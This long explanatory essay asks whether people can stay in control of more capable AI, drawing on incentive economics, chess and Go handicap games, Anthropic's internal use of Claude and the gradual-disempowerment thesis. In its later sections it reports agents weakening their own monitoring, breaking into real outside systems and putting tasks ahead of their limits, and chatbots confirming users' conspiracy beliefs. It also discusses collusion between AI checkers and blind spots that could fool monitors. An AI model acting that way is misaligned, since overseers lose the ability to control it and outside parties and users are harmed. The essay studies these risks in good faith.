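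On a flat salary of 50,000, the manager coasts. Suppose the owner instead offers 30,000 plus a bonus of 40,000 in good years. The manager then earns 50,000 on average by coasting and 62,000 on average by working hard. The higher pay is worth 52,000 to the manager after subtracting the burden of the extra effort, so the manager works hard.

| Arrangement | What the manager does | Worth to the manager | Left for the owner |
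| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat salary | Coasts | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Salary and bonus, honest accounts | Works hard | 52,000 | 118,000 |
| Salary and bonus, accounts the manager can fake | Coasts and reports a good year every time | 70,000 | 80,000 |

In the second row, the owner and the manager both do better than with a flat salary. The owner doesn't have to understand retail, but does need a profit figure that the manager can't tamper with. If the manager can tamper with it, as in the last row, the bonus leaves the owner worse off than offering no incentive.

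An auditor can help deter fraud. In a bad year, faking the accounts gains the manager $40,000, so it pays unless the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty exceeds $40,000. If the auditor catches half of all frauds, a penalty of just over $80,000 is enough, and losing the job and a good reputation could easily cost that much. If the manager is so much cleverer than the auditor that the auditor catches only one fraud in a hundred, the penalty has to exceed $4 million, which few shop managers have to lose.

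### Voters, patients and customers

Pay, law, rivals, dismissal and shared values all help keep principals in charge, and people rely on different ones in different relationships. Voters can't pay members of parliament bonuses, and as Dal Bó and colleagues point out, an election platform isn't a fully enforceable contract, so voters try to choose competent people and remove those who disappoint them. Swedish voters have evidently chosen politicians who are, on average, cleverer than they are, and can still vote them out.

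A patient usually can't judge a surgeon's work, even afterwards, but can ask another surgeon. The law also restricts who may operate. Above all, most surgeons want their patients to recover, and a patient would be foolish to rely on one who didn't, regardless of the contract.

A large company can do things that no individual could, such as design and build an airliner. In an objection to arguments for AI takeover, AI Impacts says that people mostly avoid being overpowered by companies because they keep track of which ones are trustworthy and make them compete for customers. People might do the same with AI systems.

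The comparison is encouraging, but companies have sometimes overpowered people. Tobacco companies spent decades disputing evidence that their products caused cancer. The English East India Company ruled much of India with its own army until the British government took over in 1858. Companies are also made up of people, who can resign, talk to reporters or refuse an order, and who live in the same society as their customers. A company whose work was all done by AI systems would lack most of these checks.

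Dismissal can fail too. In November 2023 OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, then reinstated him within days after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but it could not run the company without the employees who supported him.

These relationships are also limited as evidence about superintelligence because the gaps in ability are small. Members of Sweden's parliament are about 13 IQ points above the average man. A surgeon knows far more medicine than the patient but needn't be any cleverer, and the patient could learn it given enough years.

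### Hinton's mother and baby

Hinton's example of a baby that controls its mother involves a much larger gap in intelligence. A newborn can't talk, and it can't pay, sue or replace its mother, but it can get an adult out of bed four times a night. Hinton attributes this to instincts that evolution gave mothers, which make a baby's crying hard to bear and its welfare important to them. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he proposed that developers give AI systems something like maternal instincts, so that the systems would still care about people after becoming much more intelligent than them. He said he didn't know how to do this technically, but that researchers should work on it.

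Yann LeCun replied that Hinton was proposing a simplified version of an idea LeCun had advocated for years. LeCun wants AI systems that can act only to achieve goals people give them, within built-in limits, two of the most important being submission to humans and empathy. Such a system would be more like a servant than a mother, since mothers don't submit to their babies. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who spoke at the same conference, rejected the comparison with mothers and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, OpenAI's interim chief executive for a short time in 2023, preferred building cooperative relationships between people and AI systems to trying to instil human values in the systems.

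Li's objection points to a weakness in the example. A baby has a lot of influence over its mother's attention but very little control. Its mother will have it vaccinated even if it objects. Her love protects the baby's welfare, but people who want to remain in charge of their own future want more than that. Children also grow up and take over their own affairs, whereas people in the care of a superintelligence might depend on it permanently.

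Maternal care isn't perfectly reliable either, even though natural selection has shaped it for many millions of years. Some mothers neglect or abandon their babies, especially in desperate conditions. Care is also selective. A devoted mother may push other people's children aside to help her own, and an AI system devoted to one company's customers or one country's citizens could push other people aside on a larger scale.

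### Safeguards under a larger gap

Pay would probably be among the first safeguards to fail as the gap grew. The shop owner's bonus works because the manager can't get more some other way, and an agent that could take the whole shop would have little reason to work for a bonus. Katja Grace of AI Impacts notes that incentives keep even very bad people from doing much harm most of the time, but she expects incentives to work for a narrower range of aims in more capable creatures.

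Legal penalties deter an agent only if someone can detect the offence and the agent has something to lose. A court can fine the company that owns an AI system, which gives the company a reason to be careful, but the fine may not deter the system itself. Dismissal is a better safeguard in this respect, because an owner can switch a system off regardless of its goals. But the owner has to notice that something is wrong, have a replacement ready, and still control the switch. Institutional limits on what AI systems may do depend on the same conditions.

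Someone who cannot judge experts' advice can still use rival experts to check one another. Suppose someone inherits a diamond and asks two jewellers to value it separately, promising each a fee only if their valuations match. Each jeweller's best guess about what the other will write is the true value, so both have a reason to be honest. This would work just as well if the jewellers were far cleverer than the heir. It stops working if they can talk to each other, because they could agree on a low figure, buy the diamond and share the profit. Competing AI systems could check one another in this way only if people could keep them from colluding, which would become harder as the systems became more capable.

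Hinton's proposal is attractive because an agent that shares its principal's values needs no supervision. But the principal has to get those values right in advance and cannot easily tell good values from a convincing imitation. Employers partly avoid this problem by hiring people who follow rules predictably. Grace observes that they often prefer such people to employees who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. Predictable obedience is easier to check than good intentions, at least while the employer still understands what the employee is doing.

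People who expect to develop dementia face a growing gap of this kind. Many sign a power of attorney while they can still judge character, usually choosing a relative they have known for decades. Once they can no longer check the accounts or dismiss anyone, they depend on the relative's affection and on siblings, banks and courts that are as capable as the relative and can step in. Some relatives steal despite these safeguards. Humanity could likewise choose its AI systems carefully while it can still judge them, but if they became far more capable than any person, only other AI systems would be capable enough to step in.

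## Games between unequal players: chess and Go

Most adults are too close in intelligence to show what a very large gap would do. But in chess and Go, computer programs have been much stronger than any human for years. Players can also change the two sides' resources without changing their ability, by removing some of the stronger side's pieces in chess or giving the weaker side extra stones in Go. These handicap games are close to a controlled experiment on how much skill can make up for a worse starting position.

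### Elo ratings and the ceiling in chess

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, which predict results from the gap between two players. If D is the gap, the weaker player can expect this share of the points, counting a draw as half a point:

E = 1/(1 + 10^(D/400))

Equally rated players can each expect to score 50 percent. A player rated 200 points lower than the opponent can expect 24 percent, and one rated 400 points lower can expect 9 percent. For a gap of 700 points, 10^(700/400) is about 56, so the weaker player's expected score is about 1/57, or 1.7 percent.

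Vinding, who argues that AI can't repeat the step from chimpanzees to humans, uses these ratings to claim that the best humans already play chess close to perfectly. A beginner starts at about 300, and the highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. Vinding cites estimates that the best possible machine would be rated around 3600. That puts Carlsen almost 2,600 points above a beginner but only about 700 below perfection. People who picture Einstein just above the village idiot on a scale of intelligence, with machines far above both, would expect the first gap to be the smaller one.

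This is a good argument against the idea that all human ability lies within a narrow band. It's less reassuring about whether humans would keep control, since a player rated 700 points below an opponent scores, on average, fewer than two points in a hundred games.

The ceiling of 3600 may also reflect the rules of chess more than the limits of skill. Games between very strong players usually end in draws, and even a perfect player can't beat someone who makes no losing mistake. Suppose a program draws 96 of 100 games against a perfect opponent and loses the other four. It scores 48 percent, which the rating formula converts to a gap of only 14 points, however much more the perfect player understands. A handicap removes this limit, because a machine that starts without a knight has to outplay its opponent even to draw.

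### An amateur against Stockfish

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared humanity's position in a fight against a superintelligent machine to that of an amateur playing a chess grandmaster. He thought there was no point in discussing the details of such a fight, because nobody can expect to beat a superior opponent. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (2023), the blogger titotal pointed out that an amateur can beat a superior opponent who starts with few enough pieces, and tried to find out how many pieces the stronger player would have to give up.

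The opponent was Stockfish 14, one of the strongest chess programs, with an estimated rating of 3549. titotal's rating was about 1100. From an equal start, the formula predicts that titotal would score about one point in 1.3 million games.

| Pieces Stockfish started without | Games | Result for titotal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Queen | 10 | 9 wins, 1 loss |
| Two bishops | 4 | 2 wins, 2 losses |
| Rook | about 50 | 1 win, 1 draw, the rest losses |

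With only a knight missing, Stockfish won every time.

titotal's method was to avoid blunders and exchange pieces at every opportunity. By the usual count, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, so each side normally starts with 39 points apart from the king. Stockfish without its queen has 30, which gives the amateur 30 percent more. Once both sides have lost their bishops and knights, the count is 27 to 18, or 50 percent more, and Stockfish has fewer pieces left with which to set traps. An extra rook was much less useful than two extra bishops because a rook usually spends the opening shut in a corner. By the time titotal could use it, Stockfish had often won back most of the difference.

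titotal concluded that some disadvantages are too great for any intelligence to overcome. If people discovered a rogue AI early, they might have an advantage of this kind, and a less intelligent AI that they could control might help them defeat a much cleverer one. titotal admitted that the experiment revealed very little about how large the advantage would have to be. Secrets, new technology and betrayal all favour the more intelligent side, and chess has none of them. On the other hand, the machine might face all the world's armies while still depending on people for electricity.

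An advantage is also worth more to a player who knows how to use it. titotal quotes Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster and expert on handicaps, who estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master (the title below grandmaster), perhaps 600 to a player rated 1800, and about 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will probably soon lose a piece anyway.

### Programs trained to play with missing pieces

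Stockfish is a poor model of a machine trying to beat a weaker opponent, because it chooses its moves on the assumption that the other side will find the best replies. When it starts without a queen, nearly every move loses against those replies, so it has little basis for choosing the one an amateur would find hardest to answer.

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a chess program developed by volunteers that uses a neural network to judge positions. Ordinary versions also played badly with a handicap. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* describes how the network played as if its missing bishops were still on the board. The developers therefore trained new networks on games in which the stronger side starts with pieces missing. The opponents in this training reportedly included networks that imitate human players, including their mistakes. The English grandmaster Matthew Sadler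 explains that, at a handicap, playing the best moves matters much less than keeping up the tension, and that Leela often has to accept an even worse position to get a chance of winning.

Training of this kind overturned titotal's main result. The version that gives up its queen performs at a rating between 2000 and 2700, depending on how much time the players have. On Lichess, the free website where people play these versions, titotal was rated 1600 in the slower games. Even against a rating of 2000, the formula gives a 1600-rated player 9 percent of the points, whereas titotal won 90 percent of the games against Stockfish with the same handicap.

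Leela also did better against grandmasters than older programs had. The program Komodo Dragon, starting without a knight, had won 3 games, drawn 8 and lost 10 over three matches, a score of 33 percent. Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports an unofficial match at the same handicap against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, in which Leela won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2, a score of 83 percent. By the formula, that is an improvement of about 400 points if the grandmasters were equally strong.

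The American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players of fast chess, played three matches against Leela. Larry Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura drew the match in which Leela had no queen, played at the very fast time limit called bullet. He lost 14–2 at the slightly slower pace of blitz when Leela was missing a knight, and 9½–4½ when it was missing a rook. He had expected the missing rook to make more of a difference.

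### Five minutes and two hours

People make more mistakes when they hurry, so fast games exaggerate how well a machine would do against a careful opponent. Online players may also be tired or not trying very hard. In a stricter test on 29 November 2025, 19 strong players faced Leela at a club in Jerusalem, with prize money and precautions against cheating. Each player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on one home computer.

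Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 of the 31 games it started without a rook. Its opponents' ratings ranged from 1900 to 2463 and averaged 2166. Leela's 71 percent score against them corresponds to a rating of 2321, but this may be too low, because 12 of the 17 people who faced this handicap were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players are often better than their ratings suggest. Everyone who beat Leela had an accuracy score of at least 97 percent, as measured by Stockfish, while some players lost with scores of 90 to 92 percent.

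In March 2026, the project offered $300 to the first strong titled player to finish ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games. Leela started without its queen, and its opponents without one knight. With three minutes per player for the whole game, Leela scored over 86 percent against strong players in the first 300 games. The organisers then allowed an extra second for each move. Over several more days, only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, won the prize, with a score of 20–14. The next best player scored 25–32. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) estimates that Leela performed more than 100 rating points better at the faster limits, though many players had gained practice by the time of the slower games. People needed more than 70 moves on average to beat Leela, so the extra second per move gave them over a minute more in an average win. A second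 challenge, in which Leela starts without either knight, opened on 21 March.

| Leela's handicap | Human side | Time for each human player | Score, Leela first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knight | Lenderman | 15 minutes + 10 seconds a move | 15–3 |
| Knight | Nakamura | blitz | 14–2 |
| Rook | Nakamura | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 9½–4½ |
| Rook | grandmasters in the world's top 50 | mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 44½–14½ |
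| Rook | players in Jerusalem | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 22–9 |
| Queen for a knight | Xiong | 3 minutes + 1 second a move | 14–20 |

The two large sets of games in which Leela played without a rook show roughly how much extra time helps the human. Leela's performance rating was 2909 against the top grandmasters in blitz and 2321 in Jerusalem, a difference of about 600 points. In a 60-move game, the blitz players had five minutes each and the Jerusalem players had two hours, 24 times as long. If each doubling of the time helps equally, it adds about 130 points to the human side. A player who could score evenly against Leela with two hours would score about 3 percent with five minutes.

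The developers estimate that a player rated about 2600 would break even in slow games against Leela if Leela started without a knight, in which case a player rated 2800 would score about 76 percent. On that estimate, a knight is enough to offset the machine's advantage over the best humans when they have two hours to think, which supports Vinding's claim of a ceiling. In blitz, even a rook is not enough for some of the same players. The improvement of about 400 points over Komodo also came after chess programs had reached ratings close to 3600, so a program near the ceiling in normal chess can still get much better at beating people.

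### The blind spot in Go

Leela shows how much a strong program can gain by studying its opponents' weaknesses. A weak program can also beat a strong one this way, as Wang, Gleave and colleagues found in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). Stuart Russell, who named the gorilla problem, was a coauthor.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, by training a second program only on games against a fixed copy of it. The second program therefore learned to beat that one opponent rather than to play Go well. When choosing moves, it could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

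The first attacker made KataGo pass too early and lose on a technicality. This worked almost every time when KataGo played without looking ahead, and could still work when it looked ahead very little. A simple rule about when KataGo could pass was enough to stop it. Wang and colleagues then trained another attacker against the repaired version. This one leaves KataGo a small group of stones to encircle, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo does not detect the threat to its ring. Its estimate of its own chance of winning typically stays above 99 percent for most of the game, and often falls only one move before it loses the whole ring.

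Human amateurs easily beat this attacker, yet it won 97 percent of its games against KataGo when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move, a setting well above the best human level. It won 72 percent when KataGo examined 10 million, which takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. Training the attacker took about 14 percent as much computing power as training KataGo.

No set of Elo ratings can describe these results. A score of 97 percent would put the attacker about 600 points above KataGo, which is well above every professional, but the attacker loses to amateurs who would have no chance against a professional. Under the Elo formula, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. This is roughly true of people who learned the game from one another, but it failed badly for an opponent built to exploit one particular player.

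People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it by studying the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won over 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Others have since repeated the attack unaided against four other strong programs.

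### Attempts at repair

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began running some of the program's practice games, 0.08 percent at first, from positions in which such a ring was forming. The original attacker soon stopped winning. After more training, however, the attacker won 47 percent of games against a May 2023 version of KataGo by using a slightly different ring.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this repair after more than twice as much practice and tried two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they built a new Go program with a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's type caused the weakness. They then trained new attackers against each version and let the defending programs examine 65,536 positions per move.

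| Repair | Games won by a newly trained attacker |
| --- | --- |
| Practice from positions with a ring | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Different type of network | 78% |

After the nine rounds of repairs, KataGo beat all the earlier attackers. A new attacker won 81 percent of games when KataGo looked ahead only a little and 4 percent when KataGo looked further. But another attacker won the 42 percent of games shown in the table with about a quarter of the computing power that had gone into the program it was attacking. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason.

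The researchers conclude that it's easy to defend against any fixed attack but much harder to defend against all of them. To a human, the rings look much alike, and an experienced player can easily explain to a novice how to protect one. KataGo had seen many examples without learning the general idea. The newest version in these tests dates from May 2024, and the developers have since made it possible to run KataGo on the type of network behind today's language models. The third repair used a related type of network and the problem remained, so there isn't much reason to expect the new network alone to remove it.

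### Shin Jin-seo's two stones

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 in Seoul without exploiting a blind spot in its play. He started each game with two extra stones, worth about 17 points. According to a report in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin had five hours per game, whereas KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns. He lost the first game badly. He won the second by four and a half points after choosing a long, well-known opening sequence that filled a large area of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up.

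Shin won the third game by eleven and a half points, again by avoiding fights. *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网, puts his chance of winning at the start of that game at 99 percent. Estimates like this assume that both sides will play about equally well, and Shin had lost the first game with the same two-stone handicap. KataGo had also beaten other professionals overwhelmingly at this handicap, so few people had expected him to win the match.

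Like titotal against Stockfish, Shin made the game smaller and simpler when he was ahead. His success also supports Vinding's claim about ceilings. Go players used to guess that a top professional would need about three stones against a perfect opponent, and Shin needed only two against a very strong one. But three games is a small sample, and KataGo had learned mainly by playing itself. Nobody knows how Shin would do against a Go program trained specifically to beat people at a handicap, as Leela was in chess.

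### From the board to the world

Leela's developers could train it to exploit human weaknesses because chess provides quick, clear results and an enormous record of human play. A machine would have no such practice at winning a war or taking over a government. It could more easily practise narrower skills, such as persuading a customer or tricking an employee into revealing a password, because companies record millions of conversations and the result is often known within minutes. The handicap games therefore give more reason to worry about machines that manipulate individuals than about a machine that plans a perfect campaign.

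The value of time carries over more directly. In a tournament, each player has a separate clock, and in Shin's match the rules stopped KataGo from thinking during his turn. People have no guarantee of this protection outside games. A program that trades shares or breaks into computers can take thousands of actions before a committee can meet. People can sometimes give themselves more time, for example by requiring a delay before large bank transfers go through. The chess results suggest that this is a valuable defence, though it helps only if someone uses the delay to check the transfer.

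The blind spot in Go shows that a system far better than people at its task can still have a weakness that people can learn to use, which is encouraging in one way. Wang and colleagues found it because they could play an unchanging copy of KataGo as often as they liked. Developers can test their own AI systems in the same way before releasing them. Anyone fighting a machine that had already escaped would have few attempts and might have no copy to practise on. Blind spots can also help the machine, because a more capable system may be able to find a trick that fools the AI tools people rely on to watch it, however good those tools are on average.

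The handicaps in these games are also mild. Even the largest one that Leela offers, a queen and both rooks, leaves it with about half of its material by the usual point count. A machine starting out in a laboratory might have less than a millionth of the resources of the people who opposed it. No chess program can win with only a king, but a machine that started with very little might be able to earn money and recruit people, which a king can't do.

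In chess, the pieces always obey their own player, so skill can't persuade them to change sides. Cortés and Pizarro depended on people changing sides. Chess players can also see the whole board and know that a game has begun, whereas a machine could hide its aims until it had a strong position. As titotal recognised, these differences mostly favour the cleverer side in real conflicts.

The fixed rules of a game prevent a machine from inventing a new weapon, but they also prevent people from changing the law or calling in help once they start to lose. Above all, a chess player has to keep moving. Someone who is a queen ahead can't stop the game and keep the queen, even if every further move is another chance to blunder. But people who own an AI system can refuse to give it a task, or stop it halfway, as long as they can manage without the work.

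## AI systems in use: who decides

Some organisations would already find it hard to manage without AI systems. These systems outperform most people at many tasks, and they are improving quickly. On a test of reproducing research results, for example, they succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered it fifteen months later, according to *When AI builds itself* by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. If greater ability brings control, some decisions should by now have moved from people to machines. Some have, mostly because people handed them over, so it matters who could take them back.

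### Code and research at Anthropic

In September 2026 Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the code that went into Anthropic's own software, according to a securities filing summarised in 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. In May, when Claude's share was just over 80 percent, engineers still chose the work, reviewed the changes and decided which ones to accept, according to WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Says Claude Now Writes 80% of Its Production Code* (2026).

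It's hard to review code properly at this rate. Suppose an engineer wrote 100 lines a day in 2024 and a colleague could check them in 20 minutes. Checking 4,500 lines with the same care would take 15 hours. Reviewers have to check less carefully or let other AI systems do much of the checking, and either way they know less about what they are approving.

The amount of code overstates how much more the company gets done. In October 2025 Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 percent of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value.

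An AI that leads research makes more decisions than one that writes code on request. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026) explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. Claude did none of the work with complete autonomy. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) reports that the company listed about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and had Claude models rate how much of the work AI did. If the models tend to overestimate their own contribution, the 26 percent figure is too high.

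Anthropic has also tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude scored 51 percent in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. The choice of next step matters more for control than the amount of code Claude writes, because it determines the direction of the research.

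METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing about 15 employees for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and tentatively credited AI with 80 percent of the acceleration. The range was wide, from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

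About 30,000 agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, were doing research and engineering at Anthropic in August. One monitoring system checks their actions in advance. It blocked about 0.002 percent of more than a billion decisions that month, or over 20,000. Another reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which the 50 or so with the highest priority go to human reviewers. People therefore judge about one flagged transcript in 2,000, and they depend on the monitoring system to pick the right ones. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to bring in outside evaluators with about as much access as its own risk staff. That would help, but a few more people still couldn't read all the flagged transcripts.

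### Prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026, a pilot approved by Utah began letting an AI system from Nolla Health write new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review described the pilot that month in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. Doctors supervise the system less closely as the number of patients grows.

| Patients | What a doctor does | What the doctor can prevent |
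| --- | --- | --- |
| First 100 | Approves every prescription | A bad prescription, before the patient gets it |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards | Further harm to that patient |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample | Repeated mistakes, if the sample includes one |

Suppose the system chooses badly for one patient in 200. The chance of at least one bad choice is 39 percent in the first 100 patients and 92 percent in the first 500. If it chooses badly for only one patient in 2,000, doctors will probably see no mistakes in the first 500. Once doctors check only a sample, even common mistakes can take a while to find. If the system writes 1,000 prescriptions a week, five of them bad, and a doctor checks 50, the sample will include a bad one in only about 23 percent of weeks.

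As the doctor checks less, the doctor's authority shrinks. At first the doctor can veto a prescription, but later the doctor can only object after it has been issued. The company or the state decides whether to shut the system down. The state approved the pilot and can presumably end it.

Utah also limited the system's choices to a short list of treatments that patients apply to their skin, so most mistakes should be mild. The state already lets another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions, where mistakes could do more harm.

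All of this could happen with a system no smarter than a dermatologist, as long as it is good enough and more convenient. Utah could easily take the decisions back today, while the pilot is small and local doctors routinely treat acne. In ten years that might be much harder, if few young doctors had learned to treat it and patients had to wait several months to see one.

### Gradual disempowerment

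*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control through many decisions like Utah's, each of them sensible, without any AI system trying to take over. The paper argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy. But these institutions also need human work, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. The paper suggests that this second reason is easy to underestimate because nobody has ever seen a society that didn't need human work.

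In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, and about 60 percent of national income has gone to workers for over a century. People can buy things because they are paid for their work. If AI systems do that work more cheaply, firms that keep human staff and close human oversight will lose business to firms that don't. Less money will then go to workers, and firms will have less reason to make what workers want.

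People could get richer while this happened. Suppose they receive 90 percent of all income and AI-run businesses control the other 10 percent. If people's income grows by 3 percent a year and the AI-run businesses' income by 20 percent, people will be 80 percent richer after 20 years, but their share will have fallen to 30 percent. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In a worse version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many people can't afford necessities.

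Culture has had a similar safeguard. A community that adopted a destructive enough idea tended to fail, which limited how far the idea could spread. Ideas that AI systems pass to one another could spread without healthy human communities. A small early example is Sydney, an erratic and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts entered the training data for later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out much the same character in another company's model.

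Governments need people to pay taxes, work in offices and serve in the army, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. States that live off oil revenue depend less on their taxpayers and can more easily ignore them. A state that taxed AI companies and used machines as police would need very little from its citizens. If it also supported everyone who had lost a job to AI, those people would depend on a government that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues therefore doubt that people can rely on one institution to protect them when another fails.

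The argument is convincing about incentives, but it may underestimate how long good institutions can last without those incentives. Norway has earned a large income from oil for decades and is still one of the world's most democratic countries, probably because it was a democracy before it found the oil. Pensioners do well in many democracies, although few of them work or could fight. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that Norway still relies on human judges and soldiers, and that pensioners have children who can work and fight.

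According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), accounts of gradual disempowerment assume that technological progress continues without interruption. A serious accident or a long recession might interrupt it and give people time to change their minds. Kulveit and colleagues don't rely on such an interruption. They suggest laws that require human oversight of critical decisions, but expect these to be mostly stopgaps, since companies will try harder to get around a law the more money it costs them. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

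### Conversations in which users ceded judgement

Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, also worked on a study of whether individuals already let AI think for them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest for three dangers: that the AI would distort the user's view of reality, make the user's moral judgements, or take over personal decisions and actions. Each rating was none, mild, moderate or severe.

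| Finding | Share of conversations |
| --- | --- |
| Severe risk of a distorted view of reality | 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) |
| Moderate or severe risk of any of the three, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
| The same, in conversations about software development | under 1% |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% (about 1 in 2,100) |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600) |

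Some users asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner, sent its words unchanged and came back for the next message, sometimes more than 100 times in one conversation. A few regretted it and wrote things like "it wasn't me". Other users came to believe in conspiracies that Claude had confirmed. Most of this second group expressed no regret, and some ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators.

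These rates are low, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality. Users rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk more favourably than average, so a company that trains its models to please users could make the problem worse without intending to. Among rated conversations, risky ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though this may be because different people were leaving ratings.

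The exact rates are uncertain. The rating model came within one level of human raters more than 95 percent of the time, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since calling a moderate case severe counts as agreement. Rare events are also easy to overcount. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, that alone would produce a rate of 0.05 percent, two thirds of the figure for distorted reality. The study also misses cases, because many people who act on bad advice never come back to say so. It covers only Claude, looks at each conversation separately and doesn't compare Claude's advice with advice from friends, fortune tellers or online forums, which also misleads people.

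Still, the study identifies a difficulty with taking decisions back. People can stop using a chatbot at any time, but they have no reason to if they don't realise that their judgement has suffered.

### Older software

AI Impacts objects that people have long used software that does its job far better than they could, without losing power to it. Sharma and colleagues make a similar point about skills. A sailor who uses GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars has lost a skill, but can still go wherever they want.

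This is a strong argument against assuming that control passes to whatever does a job best. But a navigation app has one narrow task, and its user soon finds out whether it worked. Kulveit and colleagues point out that someone with a calculator still has to know which calculation to do, whereas AI systems increasingly decide whether a calculation is needed as well as doing it.

Even unintelligent software can harm people who can't challenge it. From 1999 the British Post Office used an accounting system called Horizon that sometimes showed money missing from branches when none was. Courts trusted the computer over the people who ran the branches, and convicted hundreds of them of theft, fraud or false accounting. Parliament overturned most of the remaining convictions in 2024. People eventually took back control, but by then some of the victims had gone to prison and some had died.

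### Agents that exceeded their permissions

AI systems have also done things that nobody authorised. Fortune reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October 2026. ABC News then reported two more, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's monitoring of them. OpenAI said this might be harmless over-persistence, but it had no satisfying explanation. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four security tests in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. Anthropic attributed the break-ins partly to a mistake in how people had set up the tests, which the models had been told were simulations. It also faulted the models for discounting signs that the systems were real and pursuing their tasks recklessly, but found no attempt at concealment.

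Neither company described an agent that wanted power for its own sake. The agents seem to have put a task ahead of the limits on it, which is roughly what the mildest form of instrumental convergence predicts. But the companies were investigating their own products, and the people affected may hear about an incident late. Australia's government learned in September that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare data portal in June, according to Information Age.

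### A delayed training run

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted this. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse.

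People at a leading AI company can evidently still decide to wait, even when waiting costs them money. Anthropic's training delay may have little effect, however. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research in the meantime, and the delay doesn't bind its competitors.

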